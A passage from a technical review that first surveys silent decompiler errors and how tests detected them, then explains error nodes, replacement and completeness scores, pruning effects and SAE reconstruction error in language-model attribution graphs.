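The first error results from an interaction between rules. The program compared a value with 128, and Ghidra's initial translation was `128 <= x`. One rule changed this to the equivalent `127 < x`. Another reduced the constant from 32 bits to 8, because 127 fits into a signed byte. A later step, meant to make the code more readable, reversed the condition to `x < 128`. But 128 does not fit into a signed byte, where the same bits mean -128. Disabling either of the first two rules corrects the output.

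The second and third errors arose even later. Ghidra had worked out the right type for both constants, but then printed them incorrectly. Until its developers fixed this in version 10.2, Ghidra could produce wrong C code even when its analysis was entirely correct.

Correcting a visible mistake can also introduce a new one. Dramko and colleagues describe a decompiler that mistakes an array of four-byte integers for an array of single bytes. The output multiplies the index by four to reach the right element, so the code behaves correctly despite the wrong type. If a reader corrects only the type, C automatically multiplies the index by four again, and the code reads the wrong element.

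### What tests of decompilers recorded

Several research groups have tested decompilers systematically. In most of these tests, the researchers decompile a program, recompile the resulting C code, and check whether the new program behaves like the original. This is a good way to find wrong output, but it is less useful for finding out whether the decompiler flagged that output, because the compiler ignores any warning left in a comment.

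An early example is Liu and Wang's *How Far We Have Come* (2020), which introduced the tool DecFuzzer. According to Gorzynski and Donaldson, DecFuzzer starts from randomly generated C programs, alters them in ways that should not affect their results on the chosen inputs, and looks for differences in behaviour. Zou and colleagues point out that it needs source code and that it cannot find errors in how a decompiler reconstructs records, because it does not support them.

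Zou and colleagues' tool, D-Helix, needs only the binary. It recompiles each decompiled function separately, expresses the return values of the original and recompiled versions as formulas over the function's inputs, and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the two formulas differ. The researchers ran it on 2,004 binaries and object files, from which Ghidra and angr produced about 93,000 decompiled functions. D-Helix reported about 4,500 of these as wrong.

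Those figures understate the error rate, because D-Helix could recompile and fully analyse only about 52,500 of the functions. It found errors in 443 of the 36,628 functions decompiled by Ghidra (1.2%) and 4,071 of the 15,877 decompiled by angr (26%). Of the 443 Ghidra errors, 222 concerned types, 130 record layout and 63 function signatures. In a sample of 500 wrong functions from angr, 30% had no body, which a reader would probably notice.

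The 1.2% figure for Ghidra may well be too low. D-Helix compares return values, so it can miss a function that returns the right value but writes the wrong data to memory. It also uses the decompiler's own initial translation of the machine code as its standard of correctness, so it cannot detect errors in that translation. Still, a clean-looking function from Ghidra was evidently more likely to be right than wrong by this measure. The tests used Ghidra 10.0 and angr 9.2.30, which are now several years old.

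Zou and colleagues observe that decompilers use special symbols for some things they cannot recover, such as Ghidra's `undefined` types, but that other errors carry no such marker and are hard to detect without testing. However, they break down the incorrectly decompiled functions by type of error, not by whether the output contained a marker. Some functions with visible markers also probably dropped out before the comparison, because D-Helix can handle Ghidra's notation for slices of bytes only in arrays.

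Gorzynski and Donaldson come closer to separating visible from invisible failures. Their tool, FuzzFlesh, generates a random control-flow graph and chooses a path through it. It turns the graph into a program that records the path taken, then decompiles, recompiles and runs that program. If the recorded path differs from the chosen one, the decompiler has probably changed the program's behaviour. They tested Ghidra, three decompilers for Java and one for C#, and found 12 new bugs. Six made a decompiler fail to produce code, and six silently produced wrong code, including four of the five bugs in Ghidra.

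The 12 bugs do not show how often failures are silent, because FuzzFlesh concentrates on control flow and its bugs are not a random sample of errors. The study's list of bugs also does not record warnings within the C code, so although a refusal is visible, some of the wrong output could have contained a warning comment.

The tool in *BIN2WRONG* (Yang and Nagy, 2025) varies more of the conditions under which a program is compiled, changing the source code, compiler, optimization settings and file format together. It then compares checksums that the original and recompiled programs calculate from their variables, and reports an error if they differ. Yang and Nagy found 48 new bugs across seven decompilers, of which developers had confirmed 30. One led to a major redesign of Binary Ninja. A difference in checksums doesn't show whether the decompiler printed a warning. Before recompiling, the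 tool replaces or removes some of the symbols that decompilers add to their output, and these may include markers.

Dramko and colleagues compared decompiled functions with their source code by hand, so they could have recorded warnings, but none of their 15 main categories of differences is for warnings. They mention one case in which Ghidra detected overlapping symbols at the same address and added a comment about it. In the 25 functions they examined for all four decompilers, they counted 2 expressions with the wrong meaning for Ghidra, 9 for Hex-Rays, 28 for RetDec and 52 for angr. RetDec tended to replace some expressions, especially text strings, with 0. angr often added arguments to function calls, which accounted for 21 of its 52 errors. The sample is small, and none of the programs had been deliberately obscured, as malware often is.

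These studies show that decompilers produce wrong code that compiles and runs, and Zou and colleagues give a rate for one kind of test. None reports what share of the wrong functions carried a warning.

Conventional decompilers tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. Dramko and colleagues quote a reverse engineer from an earlier study who said that Hex-Rays "is only wrong in specific ways". Decompilers built on language models can make arbitrary mistakes, and they don't necessarily mark which parts of their output are guesses.

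### Markers far from their causes

Even when an error produces a marker, the marker may not be where the mistake is. A wrong function signature is a common reason, because the decompiler uses it wherever the function is called. Ghidra comes with stored signatures for well-known libraries, and Zou and colleagues found that some were out of date. When they stopped Ghidra from using the stored signatures, 33 wrongly decompiled functions came out right. The cause was in a separate file, so an analyst could not have found it by studying those functions.

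Tracing an error back to its source is difficult even for a decompiler's developers. Zou and colleagues counted 151 rules in Ghidra and note that decompilers often apply rules to a single instruction hundreds of times. In the Fox-IT case, Chambers followed only four instructions, and the record still listed 41 changes. Ordinary users see only the final C code.

The Hex-Rays message `call analysis failed` illustrates the problem on a small scale. This is the code behind the documentation's example, which the previous section mentioned:

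```
push eax
push edx
push eax
call f1
call f2
```

According to the types that Hex-Rays has, `f1` uses up all three values and leaves nothing for `f2`, which supposedly takes one.

The function that Hex-Rays fails to decompile may be normal. `f1` may really take two arguments, in which case the analyst has to correct its type, or `f2` may take none. The documentation recommends checking the stack pointer throughout the function and then the types of all the functions it calls, which could mean dozens of places in a large function.

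Hex-Rays detects the mistake here only because the total number of arguments doesn't match the number of values on the stack. Suppose that `f1` takes two arguments and `f2` takes one, but Hex-Rays assigns them three and none. Both types are wrong, but the total is still three, which matches the stack. The check would report nothing, and the C code would show one argument too many in the first call and one too few in the second.

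## What is an error node, and how is its share of a graph measured?

Decompilers can make mistakes without printing any marker, but an attribution graph has an error node for every reconstruction error, however small. Working out how much each error affects the model's output is harder.

### Building the local replacement model

The full replacement model often disagrees with the original, partly because its errors build up. A poor reconstruction at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, where the CLT then has to work with activations unlike those in its training data. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each prompt, which they call the local replacement model:

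1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one. The original model computes these weights from its current activations, while the local replacement model reuses the recorded ones.
3. Freeze the normalization. The original model repeatedly rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. The local replacement model always divides by the recorded number.
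4. Replace each MLP output $y$ with the CLT's reconstruction $\hat y$.
5. At every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, add back the error term $e_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat y_c^\ell$ as a constant.

The result matches the original model exactly. The first layer receives the same token vectors, and its attention part uses the recorded attention pattern and divisor, so it produces the same output. The MLP's replacement contributes $\hat y + e$, which equals $y$ by definition. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, as does every later layer, so the final prediction is also the same.

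This holds only for one prompt. If a single word changes, the original model computes new attention patterns and the CLT makes different errors, but the local replacement model still contains the old values. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The two models can also diverge on the same prompt if a researcher changes something inside them. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which they still respond alike to such changes.

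The exact match is also no evidence that the features are good. A CLT that predicted zero everywhere would have error terms equal to the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the original exactly. Its graph would contain no features, only tokens, error nodes and outputs. To judge an explanation, a reader has to know how much of the computation the error terms account for.

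### Edges between nodes

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function. The input to each feature is therefore a sum, and the edges of the attribution graph are the terms of that sum. The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings (the vectors for the tokens before the first layer), active features, error nodes, and output nodes. Each output node represents the logit of a possible next token, which is the model's score for that token before it converts scores into probabilities.

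Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge between them as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how a vector added to the residual stream at one place arrives at another. The vector can stay at its own position, or attention can carry it to a later one, and $J$ adds up all these routes. $J$ leaves out routes through other MLPs because features and error nodes represent those separately.

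An error term enters the stream at only one layer, so its edges have a simpler formula:

$$A_{e\to t} = \left(e_c^{\ell}\right)^{T} J_{c,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

This formula carries the error vector to where the target reads and takes its dot product with the target's read direction. All the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, which the activation function then keeps or sets to zero. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that computes all the edges into one target exactly, using a single backward pass through the model.

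### A small error can have a large effect

The size of an error does not reliably indicate its effect, because the effect depends on a dot product. Suppose that an MLP's true output is $(3, 4)$ and the CLT reconstructs it as $(2, 4)$. The error term is $(1, 0)$. Its squared length is 1, only 4% of the true output's squared length of 25.

Suppose a later feature reads only the first coordinate. It receives 3, of which 2 comes from the CLT's features and 1 from the error node, so a third of its input is unexplained. If its threshold is 2.5, it would not be active without the error. Another feature that reads only the second coordinate gets nothing from the error node. A much larger error could have no effect if it pointed in a direction that nothing later in the model reads.

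Squaring also makes errors look smaller. The error in this example is 20% as long as the output, but its squared length is only 4% of the output's. FVU also uses squared lengths, so in a layer with an FVU of 27%, the error is typically about half as long as the output's deviation from its average, since the square root of 0.27 is 0.52.

### Why error nodes have no inputs

Error nodes in CLT graphs have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An error term in the local replacement model is a list of numbers fixed from one run, so nothing else in that model can affect it. In the original model, the error depends on earlier layers, because both the true MLP output and its reconstruction do. But the true output comes from the MLP's nonlinear function, so it isn't a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and edges into an error node could not be exact in the way the other edges are.

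Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A reader who traces an output back to an error node cannot trace it any further. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an error at the fifth token can depend only on the first five, but the graph does not narrow down its origin beyond that.

An earlier type of graph does include edges into errors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, a small open model, with SAEs instead of transcoders. They split each activation $x$ into a reconstruction and an error,

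$$x = \hat x + \epsilon(x),$$

and used both the features in $\hat x$ and the error $\epsilon(x)$ as nodes. One of their tasks was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verbs would change if the node took the value it has in the other sentence.

Marks and colleagues made similar estimates for edges, including those that lead into an error. This works because $\epsilon(x)$ is still a function of $x$ in their setup, so changing an earlier feature changes $x$ and therefore the error. A reader could follow information about the subject into an error node and out again toward the verb without knowing how the node represents it. These edges are less exact because they are linear estimates of effects that pass through nonlinear parts of the model.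 Hanna and colleagues consider the edges in transcoder graphs more accurate.

The errors in Pythia-70M accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but the circuits relied on them. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance suffered severely. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. They also noticed that better SAEs generally left a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality. The two scores researchers now use for attribution graphs are based on a similar idea.

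### From edges to influence

An error node may have no edge to the output and still affect it strongly through a feature. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure influence along all paths through the graph. Zhuo and colleagues set out the calculation in full. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u'\to v}|}.$$

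The inputs of each node now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the normalized weights along it, and the matrix

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. $\hat A$ covers the direct edges, $\hat A^2$ the paths with two steps, and so on. The sum is finite because edges run only from earlier to later parts of the computation.

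It may help to imagine a random walk backward from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, with probability equal to that edge's normalized weight. It stops at a node with no inputs, which must be a token embedding or an error node.

The replacement score is the probability that this walk stops at an embedding. If $t$ is the output node and $E$ is the set of embeddings,

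$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{u\in E} B_{t,u}.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. Despite its name, it does not measure how often the full replacement model predicts the right token.

The completeness score instead considers each node's inputs separately. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and embeddings. The score is the average of $f_v$, weighted by how much each node influences the output:

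$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

In Zhuo and colleagues' definition, $v$ ranges over the features and the output, and the output has a weight of 1. Embeddings and error nodes are excluded because they have no inputs to explain. Completeness gives partial credit for a path that runs through several well-explained features and then ends in an error node, while the same path adds nothing to the replacement score.

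### A worked example

An example graph has one output, one feature, one token embedding and two error nodes. The output gets 0.6 of its input from the feature, 0.2 from the embedding and 0.2 from error node 1. The feature gets 0.7 of its input from the embedding and 0.3 from error node 2.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its own input explained |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 (by definition) | 0.8 |
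| Feature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Embedding | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 | no inputs |
| Error node 1 | 0.2 | no inputs |
| Error node 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no inputs |

The replacement score is the influence of the embedding, 0.62. The two error nodes account for the other 0.38. Completeness uses only the first two rows:

$$\frac{1\times 0.8 + 0.6\times 0.7}{1+0.6} = \frac{1.22}{1.6} \approx 0.76.$$

The treatment of nodes without inputs noticeably changes the completeness score. Counting the embedding and the error nodes as fully explained, because none of their input comes from errors, would give the same graph a completeness of $2.22/2.6$, or about 0.85.

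Each score is a single number for the whole graph, but $B$ also gives the influence of each error node, so a reader can rank them. Error node 1 has slightly more influence on the output than error node 2 because it acts on the output directly, even though it supplies a smaller share of its target's input (0.2 compared with 0.3).

The two scores are closely related. In the example, the random walk takes 1.6 steps on average before it stops, which is also the denominator of the completeness score. A walk can reach an error node at most once, and it does so with a probability of one minus the replacement score. For an average of $N$ steps, this gives

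$$\text{Completeness} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{Replacement}}{N}.$$

For a given replacement score, a graph with longer paths therefore has a higher completeness score. If completeness is 0.9 and the average path has four steps, 40% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, rather than the 10% a reader might assume.

### What influence leaves out

Influence measures how strong an effect is but not whether it raises or lowers the output. Suppose a feature receives +5 from another feature and −4 from an error node. With absolute values, the error node accounts for 4/9 of the input. Ameisen and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of setting negative weights to zero. The error node would then have no influence on the feature, even though it cancels most of the feature's input. It helps to check which version a paper uses.

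Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence predicts its effect on the model's output. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature from the original model in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Influence predicted this change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports using influence to weight nodes, although the test removed features, not error terms. An error term combines everything the CLT missed at one layer and position, possibly including several unrelated things, so its influence might be less accurate.

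### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for two graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model should complete with "telephone". One graph uses their largest CLT, and the other uses per-layer transcoders, an ordinary transcoder for each layer, with the same total number of features. The CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for the other graph. These scores are apparently for this prompt only. The researchers also averaged both scores over 260 prompts and found that switching to a CLT improved them most, while adding features helped less and less.

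The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because of path length. When several layers amplify the same concept, per-layer transcoders tend to need a separate feature in each layer, while a CLT can use one feature that writes to all of them. For another prompt, about the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Each extra step is another chance for the path to pass through an error node. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, a two-step path avoids all error nodes 64% of the time and a four-step path 41% of the time, which is close to the observed scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

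Zhuo and colleagues scored four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts. They used only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but not too confidently, and where that token was fairly rare and did not appear earlier in the prompt. Their CLT with a feature budget shared among the layers had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. Error nodes therefore account for about 38% of the influence on the output but only about 10% of the typical important node's input. By the formula above, these scores correspond to an average of about 3.9 steps.

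*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports higher scores for two smaller models.

| Model and method | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT (Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders (same prompt) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with a shared budget (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.617 | 0.902 |
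| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with batch-wise selection | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with ten features per layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs (*CLT-Forge*) | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The four results for Qwen3-8B-Base are comparable because they use the same model and prompts. Among them, a better reconstruction does not always come with a better score. The CLT with JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score but the worst FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which offer more paths through features.

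The neuron circuits that Marks and colleagues used for comparison are an extreme case of the same tradeoff. They had no error terms because neurons are part of the original model and need no reconstruction. An attribution graph made of all the model's neurons would score 1 on both measures but would be very hard to read.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Ameisen and colleagues' CLT and Zhuo and colleagues' CLT have similar replacement scores, 0.61 and 0.617, but they may not explain their models equally well. One model has 18 layers and the other has 36, which affects the length of the paths and the number of places where an error can enter. FVU does not solve this problem, because CLTs with similar FVU can have different replacement scores. The CLTs in *CLT-Forge* leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained and score about 0.8, while Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT leaves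 27% unexplained and scores 0.617.

The choice of prompts also affects the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. It uses features that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token. Both scores rose with conversation length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence, but leaves the question to future work. A higher average could simply reflect longer conversations. Filters like those of Zhuo and colleagues can also affect the average, since they remove predictions that are easy for the model.

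Graphs can also differ in what they explain. Zhuo and colleagues trace only the most likely next token. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library traces the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Ameisen and colleagues weight several output nodes by their probabilities. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that researchers could also trace any direction in the model's activations, such as one that represents a refusal. A prompt can have a well-explained path to one target and a poorly explained path to another.

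Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their methods and to find prompts on which those methods perform poorly. They do not treat the scores as goals in themselves. A low score for a prompt is a useful warning, and Hanna and colleagues caution that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its influence comes from error nodes.

### How pruning adds to the error

A full attribution graph is too large to read. Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT has 360 active features per token and 36 layers, so a 20-token prompt would produce 7,200 features and 720 error nodes. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph before reading it.

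Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate influence on the remaining graph and score each edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI lists the same thresholds as the software's defaults, along with a limit of 7,500 features per graph.

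When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Pruning the only feature from the worked example leaves the output with 0.2 of its input from the embedding and 0.8 from error. Replacement and completeness both fall from 0.62 to 0.2. The CLT failed to explain only 0.38 of that 0.8. It had explained the other 0.42 through the pruned feature, which the graph no longer shows.

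Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a real graph, for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17. The CLT and its reconstruction errors are the same in every row, so the whole drop comes from pruning. A higher threshold can recover this lost completeness, but it can't remove the reconstruction errors.

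Pruning can also remove error nodes. The published pseudocode ranks them together with all other nodes, so an error node with little influence can be removed along with unimportant features. A pruned graph with few error nodes may therefore have had many more before pruning.

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only part of the graph. They start from the output, repeatedly trace the inputs of the nodes that seem most influential, and stop when they have enough. Nodes they have not yet traced count as errors, so the graph's error share depends partly on when they stop.

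The simplified diagrams in papers usually show even less than the pruned graph, because researchers select the features they consider interesting and group similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues do not score these diagrams because they often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem. Neuronpedia, a website where users can create and explore attribution graphs, does score such selections. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the replacement and completeness scores count only influence that passes through the grouped features. A low score on Neuronpedia can therefore mean that the user has not grouped many features yet, even if the transcoder reconstructed the model well.

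## Where does the unexplained part concentrate, and what does it contain?

The replacement and completeness scores summarize a whole graph, so two graphs with the same scores can have their errors in different places. If the errors are concentrated at a few layers or tokens, a reader has more reason to trust the rest of the graph. Researchers have looked for such patterns by layer, by prompt and by token. They have also studied what error terms contain, mostly in SAEs rather than transcoders.

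### The middle layers

Zhuo and colleagues measured FVU in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. One of their CLTs used exactly ten features per token in every layer, which makes the layers easy to compare. Its FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, rose to over 40% in layers 15–19, and fell to under 4% in the last layer.

Ten features may be too few for the middle layers. The CLT with a shared budget tests this, because training could move its features to wherever they reduced the error most. It ended up with 12–14 active features in most of layers 10–22 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. Across layers 5–27, the number of active features in a layer had a correlation of 0.85 with that layer's FVU under the fixed budget. But the extra features lowered the FVU in layers 15–19 by only 1.3–1.6 percentage points, and the FVU rose in the last nine layers, which had lost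 features.

The CLT with JumpReLU concentrated its features even more, with about 28 per token in the layer where it used the most, which was again in the middle. It still reconstructed every layer worse than the CLT with the shared budget, but that comparison is less informative because 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating. Even so, the middle layers seem to be harder to reconstruct whatever the budget, at least for this model and CLTs of this size.

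A large error in layer 17 is therefore normal. An error equally large relative to the output would be unusual in layer 2 and might mean something is odd about the prompt. Neither observation shows how much the error node influences the output.

Other researchers have found that SAEs reconstruct tokens near the beginning of a text more easily, so an average over long texts may overstate the error in a short prompt. Many of the prompts that researchers trace are only a sentence long. Zhuo and colleagues' figures do not cover the first token of a sequence, because they discarded tokens with extremely large activations, and almost all of those were first tokens.

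### Garbled prompts and difficult tokens

The clearest example of errors gathering in one place comes from Ameisen and colleagues. They asked a model to write an office macro that finds and steals passwords, but most of the request had scrambled spelling and random capital letters, as in `TAhT SEaRChEs`. The model refused. The attribution graph has features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to its origin. A reader can't tell from the graph whether the model worked out that the request was about stealing passwords or reacted to the strange spelling.

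The gap in this graph is easy to find because it covers a known stretch of the prompt, but that is also the stretch a reader would most want explained. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the result, since the prompt is very different from ordinary text and the CLT was likely to reconstruct it poorly.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs, where inputs unlike the training data need more features to describe them and often have a larger reconstruction error. One of the SAEs it studies has 65,536 features and was trained on a large collection of chatbot conversations. A CLT with a fixed budget of active features can't use more of them for an unusual prompt, so an even larger share of that prompt would presumably end up in the error nodes.

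Difficult tokens also tend to stay difficult when the dictionary grows. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They predicted the squared length of the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the squared length of the smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were good, but less accurate when the SAEs differed more in size. A larger dictionary therefore mostly shrinks the errors without moving them to different tokens, so a small SAE is enough to find out which passages will be hard for a large one.

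### Linear and nonlinear error

Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved part of a model's mechanisms "dark matter". They attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. If that were the only cause, bigger dictionaries would eventually remove the error. Engels and colleagues looked for evidence of other causes by checking how much of an SAE's error they could predict from its input activation.

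They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because of the position effect. This gave about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and the rest to test them. With $x$ for the activation and $e = x - \hat x$ for the SAE's error, the two regressions were

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 \approx a^{T}x \qquad\text{and}\qquad e \approx Bx,$$

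where $a$ is a vector and $B$ a matrix. The first predicts only how large the error is, and it explained 70–95% of the variance, depending on the SAE. The second predicts the whole error vector, including its direction, and explained 15–72%. Engels and colleagues summarize this as more than 90% of the error's length and about half of the vector itself.

Simple explanations do not account for these figures. The full activation predicted the size of the error better than token identity, the number of active features or the activation's length did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. SAEs also tend to make their reconstructions slightly too short, by about 10% in the Gemma models. If the regression had only picked up this shrinkage, the predicted errors would point in almost the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity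 was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues suggest that an SAE's error has three sources. Suppose that an activation is a sum of features with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part that no short list of features can describe, and that the SAE has learned only the $m$ most common features. The error is then

$$e = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x).$$

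The sum contains the features that the SAE has not learned. The last term is the difference between the true contributions of the learned features and the SAE's version of them.

A small example shows why a linear regression can partly separate these sources. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, each holding one feature, and an SAE has learned only the first two. Every reconstruction lacks the third feature, so the error always contains it in full. A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and zeroes the others predicts this error exactly. Now suppose the SAE's first feature has a threshold of 1. The SAE sets a true value of 0.8 to zero, leaving an error of 0.8, but it reproduces a true value of 1.2 with no error. No linear function of that value can predict both errors.

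On this account, the linear part of the error consists mostly of the dense part and features the SAE hasn't yet learned. The nonlinear part, which the regression can't predict, consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. An error node in a graph therefore represents something the model computed if it is mostly unlearned features, but partly reflects the tool used to interpret the model if it is mostly introduced mistakes.

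Several results support this account. When the dictionary grew but the number of active features stayed fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models. Only the linear part shrank, as expected if a larger dictionary learns its new features from that part. The same was true for individual tokens. In other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank a little.

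Engels and colleagues also built artificial activations from features an SAE had learned, so they knew the correct answer in advance. They added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method worked less well on artificial activations made from random vectors, so it seems to depend on the features' realistic structure.

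As a more direct test, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error. If the linear part consists of unlearned features, a new SAE should find them. The SAE trained on the linear part did somewhat better, leaving 54% of the variance unexplained compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Its features were also about five percentage points more interpretable, as judged by whether a language model could use a description of a feature to predict where it activates. These differences are modest. An SAE can explain about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, so that part isn't pure noise.

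The nonlinear part also affects what the model does. Engels and colleagues inserted an SAE's reconstruction into the model and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. In both cases, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have had a slightly larger effect.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same analysis to SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors on that text than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and a smaller share of their error was linear. This fits the idea that the linear part contains learnable features, since an SAE that covers only one subject can learn more of its details. The contents of an error term therefore depend on the SAE's training data as well as on the model.

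It isn't clear how well these results carry over to attribution graphs. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear function of its input, so its error could be hard to predict from the input even if the error consisted entirely of unlearned features.

### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

If error terms contain features that the model uses, removing them should do more damage than removing random noise of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations in the residual stream with SAE reconstructions. For comparison, Gurnee replaced them with random points at the same distance from the original. The measure of damage was the KL divergence,

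$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the next token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the replacement. It is zero if the replacement changes nothing.

The SAE reconstructions caused about 2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee corrected the reconstructions' length or replaced only a single token's activation, so neither shrinkage nor errors building up across tokens could explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes that the usual measures of reconstruction do not capture.

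Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random step is therefore mostly in directions that matter little to the model. As a better baseline, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations from other texts. They did the same with artificial activations that had the same pattern of variation as real ones.

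Both new baselines caused roughly as much divergence as the SAE errors. In layer 6, which Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely, the curves nearly coincided. A difference remained in some other layers, and they leave its cause open.

This result removes the suspicion that SAE errors are unusually destructive, but they still do damage. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, so an SAE error does about as much damage as a random mixture of real features of the same size. We would expect this if the error consisted largely of features that the SAE missed or measured wrongly, although other kinds of error might have the same average effect.

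The damage done by SAE errors also varies widely around the average. For a handful of tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE error with 500 random errors of the same size. Some SAE errors did about as much damage as a typical random one, while others did far more. Tokens with unusually harmful errors at one layer tended to have them at other layers too. Across the whole dataset, the damage did not correlate with how common a token was, although the worst tokens looked rare. Gurnee concluded that the failures depend more on context than on the token itself, which makes them hard to predict from the text alone.

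### What error nodes do in one circuit

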